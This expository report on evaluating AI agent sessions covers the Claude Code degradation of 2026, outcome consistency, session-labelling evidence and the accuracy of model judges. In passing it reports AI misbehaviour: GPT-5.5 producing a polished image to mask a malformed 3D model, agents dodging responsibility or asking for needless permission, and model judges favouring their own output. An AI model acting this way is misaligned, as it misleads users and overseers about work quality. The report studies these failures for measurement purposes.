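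The size of the collapse probably doesn't carry over to current agents. The models were small or old, and Şenol left out a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. The models also had to work everything out from the conversation, while a booking agent can look up the booking again. The result for the quality measures may well apply more widely, since any agent can reason correctly from a wrong starting point, but it needs testing on more than one model.

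Another difficulty in detecting such a decline is that accuracy began to fall in the first few turns, so the conversations had no healthy stretch to use as a reference. An operator could instead give a fresh copy of the model the latest question and the verified state of the booking, then compare its answer with the one from the session. Şenol recommends this kind of comparison but did not test it. The more direct remedy is to store the task's state in a database and send the current version with each request.

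### Degraded service: Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. In early March 2026, users began complaining that it had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which appeared on 23 April, there were three causes:

| Change | In effect | Affected models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
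| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

**Reasoning effort** controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Anthropic set the default to "high" when it brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in an in-product message. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium,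 so the company switched the default back to high on 7 April.

**The deletion of earlier reasoning** was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The bug also prevented requests from using the cache that makes repeated requests cheaper, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users ran through their usage allowances so quickly.

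**The length limits** were meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt to see what each did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

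#### Why Anthropic missed the faults at first

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

Internal use didn't help much, because many employees had a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one. The deletion bug was especially hard to find, and engineers took more than a week to identify its cause. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An unrelated change to how the product displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tried the public version.

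The evaluations were too narrow to show the harm from the length limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal evaluations and use caught none of the three problems. That is a little harsh for the effort setting, because Anthropic had measured a small loss before the release and accepted it, but misjudged how much users would mind.

The other two changes fit the definition of a grey failure closely, since users experienced a fault while the company's own checks looked healthy.

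#### Which kind of degradation was it?

Lowering the default effort from high to medium degraded the service compared with sessions in February, although many individual sessions at medium effort were presumably still good.

The deletion bug caused a decline within sessions, which an engineer could find by comparing the turns before the idle hour with those after it. It also degraded the service, by an amount that depended on how many sessions contained such a pause. Suppose 10% of sessions do, and the bug raises their rate of bad outcomes from 10% to 20%. The overall rate then rises only from 10% to 11%, which is easy to miss unless someone looks at resumed sessions separately. Some sessions were probably degraded too, because the agent finished the job but used far more of the user's allowance than it should have.

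The length limits degraded only the service as a whole. If an agent used to solve 80 of 100 test tasks, a 3% drop leaves it solving about 78, or 77 if the figure means percentage points. Nobody could pick out the two or three extra failures by reading sessions one at a time, because any of them might also have happened under the old prompt.

Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reported that Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and that an account run by the company said the models themselves "didn't regress". Both statements can be true even if the service got worse. Claude Code users get the model together with its default settings, its system prompt and the software that manages its memory, and all three changes were to these other parts rather than the model.

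The lower effort setting should also count as degradation, though this is less obvious because Anthropic chose it for a reason. A baseline comparison measures what changed, regardless of why. If the operator reset the baseline after every deliberate change, no deliberate change could ever count as degradation. The new balance between speed and quality was arguably reasonable, and users could change the setting, but quality still fell as speed improved, and the operator should report both.

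The session success rate can hide such a trade. Suppose that at high effort, 850 of 1,000 sessions are good, 100 are degraded because they are too slow, and 50 are bad. At medium effort, 900 are good, 20 are degraded and 80 are bad. The success rate has risen from 85% to 90%, but 60% more sessions leave the user with code that doesn't work. Operators who make this trade should track bad and degraded sessions separately, and keep comparing with the old baseline until they know that users accept the change. In Anthropic's case, most users kept the medium default but told the company they would rather start from higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

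#### What users objected to

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that some felt "gaslit" after weeks of the company implying that nothing was wrong, and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most need notice during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause.

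Others suspected that Anthropic was saving money. One commenter quoted by InfoQ called latency "a convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic told Nolan that computing power was a constraint across the industry but that these problems had specific technical causes. Lower effort and shorter histories make a service faster and cheaper to run, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the changes. Another commenter objected to Anthropic changing the system prompt after publishing benchmark results that used an older one. That complaint is reasonable whatever the motive was, because the published results then come from a product that users no longer have.

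Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, supplied the most detailed outside evidence. InfoQ reports that her audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls showed Claude Code shifting from reading files first to editing them first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that her team automatically checked for sessions in which the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The check found none in early March, then about ten a day.

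The timing of the violations in her audit matches Anthropic's account, but she dated the wider decline to about February, before any of the three changes. Either something else was also wrong, or her measures picked up a change that didn't affect quality. Anthropic had, for instance, made the model's reasoning less visible in the product. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said this didn't affect how the model worked, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

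Techzine also covered a dispute over benchmark results that seemed to confirm the decline. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the earlier and later scores came from different sets of tests, and found only limited differences where the sets overlapped. Such choices made estimates of the decline vary enormously, so an estimate is not much use without its measure and baseline. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure came from one evaluation of one change.

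#### The earlier faults of 2025

The same bug can look small or widespread depending on what you count. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse at various times in August and early September 2025. One of them sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong server.

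Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison recorded a fault in Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. He also remarked that complaints about declining models are often unfounded. This reputation for false alarms makes genuine cases harder to recognise.

Anthropic's evaluations also did not detect the problems users noticed in 2025, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. But the 2026 faults were in the software around the model, so a test that called the model directly would not have detected them.

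### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent can complete a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday, even if nobody changes anything. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how reliable an agent is, because reliability describes its performance over repeated runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure part of it with a score for outcome consistency. They run each task several times, calculate the share of runs that succeed, and combine the results:

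**C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²**

Here T is the number of tasks, p is the success rate on one task, and the sum runs over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each. Agent A completes eight of the tasks every time and never completes the other two. Agent B completes every task in four out of five attempts. Both have a success rate of 80%, but A has a consistency of 1 and B only 0.36. An airline could give A the eight kinds of request it handles and send the other two to staff. It couldn't divide the work this way with B, because any kind of request might fail.

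An agent that fails every task also has a perfect consistency of 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Using five runs per task makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, its true consistency would be 0, but its expected score from five runs would be 0.2, because small samples rarely split evenly between successes and failures.

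Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that can browse the web and handle files, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They ran each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, but results still varied between runs.

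Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Costs also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA, so a single session that exceeds its cost limit may also have done so by chance.

The researchers then changed the conditions and compared accuracy with the normal runs, much as an operator compares a service with its baseline. When they made tools fail at random, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Many models lost more accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. This matters in practice because an airline's customers, for example, will phrase the same request in hundreds of ways. These results come from one agent program per benchmark,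 and other programs might do better or worse.

How reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but may be unacceptable when it acts alone. A programmer who reads the agent's code before using it can catch many of its failures.

Live requests rarely repeat exactly, so an operator has to repeat the same tasks deliberately. The airline could run a fixed set of booking tasks five times each night against a copy of its database and keep each task's success rate as a baseline. An average alone would not be enough, because if the booking agent went from A's pattern to B's, the average would stay at 80% while the eight kinds of request that used to be safe would now have a one-in-five chance of failure. The nightly tasks also need to resemble real use.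 A set like this would have missed Claude Code's deletion bug unless one of the tasks included a pause of more than an hour.

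## What evidence shows how a session went?

The best way for an operator to label a session is to check its result, but many sessions leave no result that a program can check, and most customers never say how things went. The operator then has to rely on weaker evidence.

### Outcome checks

An outcome check shows directly whether the agent met the goal, for example whether the booking database has the customer on the 12th. It misleads when it tests something slightly different from the goal. If the check only confirms that the booking changed, it will pass even when the agent booked the customer on the 19th.

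Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives an idea of how often such evidence exists. A model read each session and judged whether the user had succeeded. To count as "verified", a success also needed at least one hard signal, such as passing tests or a code commit that matched the work. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success in 34% and at least partial success in 89%. Some of the gap is partial successes, but some is probably successful work that left no hard signal.

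Explicit confirmation from the user also counted towards verification. Managers' sessions were verified slightly more often than software engineers', and Anthropic suggests that managers may simply be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they want.

A booking agent is easier to check, because every flight change leaves a database entry.

### System events

Errors, timeouts and retries are normally recorded for every session. They can prove some violations, such as a double charge, but they are poor evidence of whether the goal was met, as the wrong-Thursday booking showed.

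In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how the coding tool Cursor handles errors. Cursor's engineers treat any error of an unknown type as a bug in their own software. They sort expected errors by cause, such as a mistake by the model, an outage at a supplier or a cancellation by the user. Some errors are still ambiguous, such as a search that times out, which may happen because the tool is slow or because the user's codebase is enormous. Even an error the agent recovers from stays in the model's context and can make its later decisions worse.

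### Explicit ratings

A rating is the user's own judgment of a session, but few users give one. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) asked users of the coding agent OpenHands to give a rating of one to five stars each time the agent stopped work. About 5% of sessions got a rating, and the average was 4.07. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that 86% of ratings in ChatGPT were thumbs-up.

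These averages describe the people who chose to rate. Suppose 1,000 customers use the booking agent, of whom 800 are satisfied and 200 are not:

| Who rates | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of satisfied and 10% of dissatisfied customers | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| 5% of satisfied and 1% of dissatisfied customers | 40 | 2 | 95% |

The true figure is 80% in both rows. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because 100,000 customers with the same rating habits would produce the same percentages. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, ChatGPT's 86% would mean that about 75% of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to rate, it would mean that about 92% were.

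A change in who leaves ratings can also look like a change in quality. If the airline moves its rating button to the confirmation page, customers who never get a confirmation can no longer rate their sessions, and the average rating goes up. Checking the outcomes of a random sample of sessions, rated or not, avoids this problem.

Chen and colleagues tried to predict the missing ratings from 15 features of each session. The most informative were the sentiment of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code to the repository. The best predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.29, which is far too weak to label a single session. They were more useful for comparing two versions of the agent, where combining them with real ratings narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%. But the method assumes that rated sessions are representative of the rest. If they aren't, the estimate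 is still biased, even with the narrower interval.

### What users write next

A user's next message often contains a reaction to the last reply. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) tested whether these reactions could make up for the lack of ratings. It studied Cider Chat, an assistant in a programming tool that Google uses internally. The data covered about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns, from a random sample of 372 professional developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in 2025.

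Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, rated the sentiment of each message on a five-point scale. It often misclassified pasted error logs as anger, so a second step removed any logs from messages rated negative, and the model then rated what the developer had written. The first message of a conversation got no score because there was no earlier reply to react to.

Developers had rated only 0.6% of turns, while the model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8%. Two of the researchers then labelled 50 turns from each of the model's three classes, reading the surrounding conversation as well:

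| Model's label | Share of all turns | Agreement with human label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | about 7% | 85% |
| Neutral | about 75% | 75% |
| Positive | about 1% | 69% |
| No score (first message) | about 17% | – |

A negative label was therefore usually right. But the researchers disagreed with a quarter of the neutral labels, which were by far the largest group. If the sample was typical, the model missed a reaction in about 19% of all turns, more than twice the share in which it found one.

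About a third of the conversations had only one message from the developer, so they got no score. These could include some of the best sessions, where the first answer was right, and some of the worst, where the developer gave up.

Nam and colleagues also compared each developer's average sentiment over four weeks with whether they used the tool again in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who returned. A weak correlation is unsurprising in a workplace, where people may keep using a tool that annoys them.

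OpenAI applied a similar idea to ChatGPT, using a model to classify interactions as good, bad or unknown from the user's next message. Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of human annotators using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. The model's kappa with the majority human label was 0.14, and the humans averaged only 0.20 with each other. The two researchers in the Google study had reached 0.72, probably in part because they could read the assistant's replies, which OpenAI's annotators could not.

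#### Complaints and praise

Even a message that everyone reads the same way may not be about a fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort negative feedback from real conversations. The model classified only 47.9% of it as applying to anyone who might ask the same question, and the rest as personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A customer who sees the new seat and says they would prefer the aisle is also adding a request, not reporting a mistake.

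When users do point out a real fault, it may be one that a model reading the session would miss. In another experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user. A model then revised each answer with and without simulated feedback. When only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model comparing the two revisions preferred the corrected one just 55% of the time.

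Praise can be misleading too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some users praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. An airline customer will also be pleased with an agent that waives the €40 fee against policy. Praise was rare in the study. Most feedback was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out an error or asking for missing information.

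### Self-reported dissatisfaction

An outside reader can only guess what a user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. The English data had 107 conversations with 824 user messages, 17.8% of which directly followed a marked reply.

Several programs ranked the messages by how likely they were to reflect dissatisfaction. They were scored on average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that actually reflect dissatisfaction, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random ranking would score 17.8%. The best program, a small model trained on the task, scored about 33%. GPT-5.1, which was given only instructions and at most two examples, scored about 26%.

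What the user wrote after ChatGPT's reply added surprisingly little, since the same small model scored 32% when it saw only the reply. The trained models' scores may be somewhat inflated, because messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets.

The examples show why dissatisfaction is hard to infer from a user's messages. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then asked for "5 more" after a reply the user had marked as dissatisfying. Another user abruptly pasted a line of code. GPT-5.1 classified this as dissatisfaction, but the user had not marked the reply as dissatisfying. Signs that helped in English also did not clearly help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though those datasets were very small.

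An average precision of 33% means that about two in three flagged messages are false alarms. The flags are not accurate enough to label a session, but they are still useful for choosing what to read, since a reviewer would find nearly twice as many dissatisfied users as in a random sample.

Detection errors accumulate over a session. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of messages from satisfied users, and its errors are independent, a session with eight such messages has a 57% chance of at least one false flag. Even a correct flag shows only that one reply disappointed the user, and a session in which the user corrects the agent once can still be good.

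### What users do next

**Asking again or interrupting.** *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. Yet a model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100. Correcting an agent is normal, so the number of corrections matters more than whether there were any.

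**Leaving.** A customer who asks about the change fee and disappears may have got the answer or lost patience.

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares clicks with user success in Microsoft's search engine, which now answers many questions on the results page. Trained judges watched recordings of whole search sessions and found that 53.2% of searches without a click had succeeded, while 6.5% of those with a click had failed. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary traffic.

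The researchers then built a model that combined time on the page, scrolling and reworded searches. On searches without a click, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.45 for the company's earlier rule. Each signal is ambiguous by itself. For example, a long time on the page can mean that someone is reading the answer or can't find it.

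Abandoned sessions may also be missing from the data. The average rating in SWE-chat was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each deserved a zero.

A count of returning customers mixes good and bad signs unless it records why each person came back. Someone who returns a month later to book another trip probably trusts the agent, but a return the next day about the same booking probably means there is a problem.

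Whether users keep or undo an agent's work is evidence of how the session went. Cursor tracks what share of the agent's code is still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the developers' commits. The airline's equivalent would be the share of customers who reverse a flight change soon after the agent makes it.

Work can survive because it is good or because nobody checked it. When agents wrote practically all of the committed code, 65.0% of their output survived, compared with 55.9% when developers wrote some of the code. But the agent-written commits introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Work can also be undone for reasons unrelated to its quality, as when a customer reverses a flight change because their meeting moved.

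### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

Evidence that arrives after a session, such as a complaint or a disputed card payment, is available for few sessions and may have nothing to do with the agent. A customer can miss a flight because of traffic, or complain about a fee that the agent quoted correctly. Before changing a session's label, the operator should trace the event back to something in the session.

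A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a session went well, since many people with a problem never complain. Some operators also have no way to learn what happened after a session. For example, Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used or discarded the code from the sessions it studied.

### What privacy limits remove

Operators often can't read their own sessions freely. In the ChatGPT study, one model removed personal details from the messages and other models classified the messages, so no researcher saw a user's words. The annotators who tested the classifiers used a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test results may not hold for ChatGPT's own users, and nobody could read a doubtful conversation to see what went wrong.

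Telemetry can provide a partial check on session labels without anyone reading the sessions. Anthropic found recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions its model classified as creating or modifying code. This supports the model's labels for the type of work, but it would not support labels for the quality of that work.

Privacy rules also remove some sessions entirely. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, users who opted out of sharing their data for training, and users who said they were under 18. If people are more likely to delete a conversation that went badly, the remaining sessions understate the share of bad ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions are bad, and customers delete 30 of the bad ones and 20 of the others. The share of bad sessions then appears to be 7.4% instead of 10%. The operator should at least report how many sessions are missing.

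Companies that supply a model to other businesses may see even less. Anthropic can link a user's requests in Claude Code, its own product, but it can't reconstruct sessions from actions that come through its API. It has to analyse those actions one at a time, so only the business that runs the agent can label the sessions.

### When the evidence conflicts

No standard ranks these kinds of evidence. The following order is a proposal, with the strongest evidence first:

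| Evidence | What it can do |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome checks and records of the agent's actions | Settle the label |
| A reading of the full trace against the stated goal and constraints | Settle the label if no record does |
| A specific complaint, a repeated request or undone work | Prompt a check or a reading |
| Ratings and tone | Help choose which sessions to review |
| The agent's own report of success | Nothing |

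A person or a model judge can read the trace, as long as the operator has measured how often that reader is wrong. A later outcome check replaces an earlier one if both test the same goal and nothing unrelated has changed the booking between the two checks.

Several weak signals together are not strong evidence of how a session went. A customer who thanks the agent, gives it five stars and never complains may not have noticed yet that the agent got a date wrong.

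A specific complaint needs more care, because it can show that the check was wrong. Suppose the database shows the customer booked for the 12th, as the recorded goal requires, but the customer writes that they asked for the 19th. Somebody should reread the request before trusting the check. If the customer did ask for the 19th, the recorded goal was wrong and the session is bad.

A session is unknown if neither the records nor a reading of the trace can show whether the agent met the goal and kept the hard constraints. It is also unknown if two strong pieces of evidence conflict and nobody can tell which is wrong. A proven violation or missed goal makes the session bad, even if other evidence is missing or conflicting.

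For example, a customer hears about the €40 fee, leaves and never comes back, and the database still shows Tuesday's flight. If the agent quoted the wrong fee, the session is bad. If the agent quoted the right fee and respected the customer's written reply that it was too expensive, the session is good. If the fee was right but the customer wrote nothing, they may have decided against paying or given up on the agent, so the session should stay unknown.

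## How reliable are labels from people and model judges?

When no record shows how a session should be labeled, a person or a model has to read the trace and label it, and both make mistakes. An operator can estimate how many by having two people label the same sessions separately and then comparing a model judge's labels with theirs.

### The labelling guide

A labelling guide contains the definition of each label, the hard constraints, the stated limits and the evidence that labellers should look at. It also needs examples, and borderline ones help most, because labellers can recognise obvious failures, such as a crash, without a guide. For the booking agent, the guide might explain that a customer who replies "OK, Thursday then" after hearing about the €40 fee has agreed to pay it, while one who asks what time Thursday's flight leaves has not.

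A team can build the guide in rounds:

1. Someone who knows the airline's policy drafts the criteria and tries them on a few dozen sessions.
2. Two people label a fresh random sample without seeing each other's labels.
3. They discuss the sessions on which they disagree, and a third person settles any that they can't resolve.
4. The team rewrites the criteria behind the disagreements and repeats the exercise on new sessions, since the labellers will remember the old ones.

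The team should calculate agreement using the labels from before the discussion. For example, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, compares the annotators' labels with those the reviewers gave before seeing the annotators' work.

A model judge should be used only after people agree with each other. The protocol in *Skill Coverage* (2026) first compares different people's labels with each other, then compares the judge's labels with the human ones on the same sample. It freezes the judge's prompt and evidence format only after both comparisons.

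In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 sessions using exactly the same information as the model judge, without knowing its verdicts. This makes the comparison fair, but it can hide errors caused by missing information. For example, if neither the judge nor the experts see the booking record, they may agree on the wrong label. Someone with full access should therefore label a few of the sessions too.

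### Cohen's kappa

Two people who handed out labels at random would still agree on some sessions, and when nearly all sessions are good, they would agree on most. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 sessions:

| | Ben: bad | Ben: not bad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana: bad** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Ana: not bad** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

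They agree on 90 sessions, so their observed agreement is 0.90. Ana calls 10% of sessions bad and Ben 12%. If they had labeled sessions at random at those rates, both would have chosen "bad" in 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of sessions and "not bad" in 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.804.

**κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.49**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ana and Ben agreed on 90% of the sessions, but on only six of the 16 that at least one of them called bad. If half of the sessions had been bad and they had agreed on 45 good and 45 bad ones, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between services with very different shares of bad sessions.

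Nine graduate students labelled 931 sessions of agents operating Android phones for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Two to four students labelled each session, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time on average. About half of the sessions were successes, so this corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.77.

A low kappa can come from careless labelling. In that case, the disagreements are scattered, and the same person often labels a session differently when they see it again a week later.

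Vague criteria make labelers disagree in a more regular pattern. Ana might always count a transfer to staff as meeting the goal, while Ben never does. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, had two models look for "overclaiming" in the same sessions. One flagged 53 cases and the other flagged 15, and their kappa was 0.21. More careful reading won't fix a criterion like this, and Ren and Ahn dropped it until they had a better definition.

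Some cases are borderline. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), three annotators sorted agents by industry and reached a mean kappa of 0.636. They disagreed mainly about agents that plausibly fit two industries, such as corporate services and finance, and a fourth expert settled the disagreements. Session labels don't have to force such a choice. If careful labellers still can't tell whether a customer agreed to the fee, the session should be labelled unknown.

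High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. If Ana and Ben both believe that a polite refusal is always correct, they will agree on the wrong label when the agent politely refuses a change that the airline's policy permits.

### What deployers do

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or a pilot. Among those who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human checks, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks, with many using more than one method.

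Only 31 people answered that question, so the true figure for human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample also wasn't random. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and the survey probably reached mainly people in the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

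In the case studies, every team that used a model judge also used human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and the team sends low-confidence cases to experts. Experts also check a random sample of the high-confidence cases, because those judgments can be wrong too.

Suppose a judge is unsure about 100 of the airline's 1,000 sessions. Experts read all 100, plus 45 chosen at random from the other 900. If three of those 45 are labeled wrong, the best estimate is that the 900 contain 60 wrong labels. An airline that reviewed only the uncertain sessions would miss them all.

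### How a model judge works

A model judge gets a prompt with the written criteria, the session's trace and often the results of automatic checks. The judge in *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) returns a pass or fail, a label for the visible symptom, such as a missing step, and a short description. It does not get the agent's code or prompt, and it is not asked to explain causes. Where a deterministic check such as a unit test exists, its result overrides the judge's verdict.

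*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that model judges can be lenient, rate longer answers and their own output more highly, and change their verdicts depending on the order in which two answers appear. Order doesn't matter when a judge labels one session at a time, but the other biases might. Tone can also mislead judges, as Advani found with confident closing messages.

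*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) documented models' preference for their own output, and newer models show it too. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. This doesn't show how much a judge would inflate session labels, but an airline whose agent and judge use the same model should check for it.

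A polished result can hide a failure. In one example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model but used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom. A judge that examined only the picture would probably pass the work. The Center built a model judge for its benchmark but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

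### Tests on whole agent sessions

An operator needs two numbers to describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad sessions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other sessions that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a judge that never flags anything is 90% accurate if 10% of sessions are bad.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested judges of web agents and found that none exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the sessions each judge marked as successful had failed. The web-agent benchmarks' own rule-based checks identified only 55.9% of the successful sessions, because they rejected others over differences that didn't matter.

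*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 sessions from the same collection. When general-purpose language models marked a session as successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time. But they identified only 35% to 65% of the successful sessions, so an operator using them to find bad sessions would get many false alarms. The judges were given text without screenshots, which may have made some successes hard to confirm.

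Wang and colleagues tested six methods for judging phone agents, each with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple method that gave the model the task, the actions and a sample of screenshots did about as well as more elaborate ones.

The choice of model also changed the kind of error. Wang and colleagues looked at the sessions that at least four of five methods got wrong:

| Judge's model | Sessions | Successes marked as failures | Failures marked as successes |
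| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78 | 7 | 71 |

GPT-5-mini often relied too much on the last screenshot and missed tasks that the agent had completed earlier. Qwen tended to accept partial work or overlook a condition, such as a requirement that a car park be the nearest one. An operator who switched from GPT-5-mini to Qwen could see the reported share of bad sessions fall sharply with no change in the agent.

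Model judges can agree closely with people when the question is only whether the agent completed the task. *EVIDENT* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 126 sessions of agents that operate graphical interfaces. Each session received one of four labels, and the judges matched the human label in 88% to 92% of sessions, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.87. They seldom disagreed with people about task success. They disagreed more often about whether the agent had proper evidence for its answer, especially when that evidence was visual.

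#### Judging sessions with planted faults

Human labels can be wrong, so Mohammadi built sessions whose correct labels were known in advance. A scripted agent handled each case correctly at a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written refund procedure. A program then made copies of these sessions with one fault in each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. This produced 100 clean sessions and 300 faulty ones.

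| Judge | Faulty sessions flagged | Clean sessions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, request and final reply only | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The 8-billion-parameter model found almost every fault, but only because it flagged almost everything.

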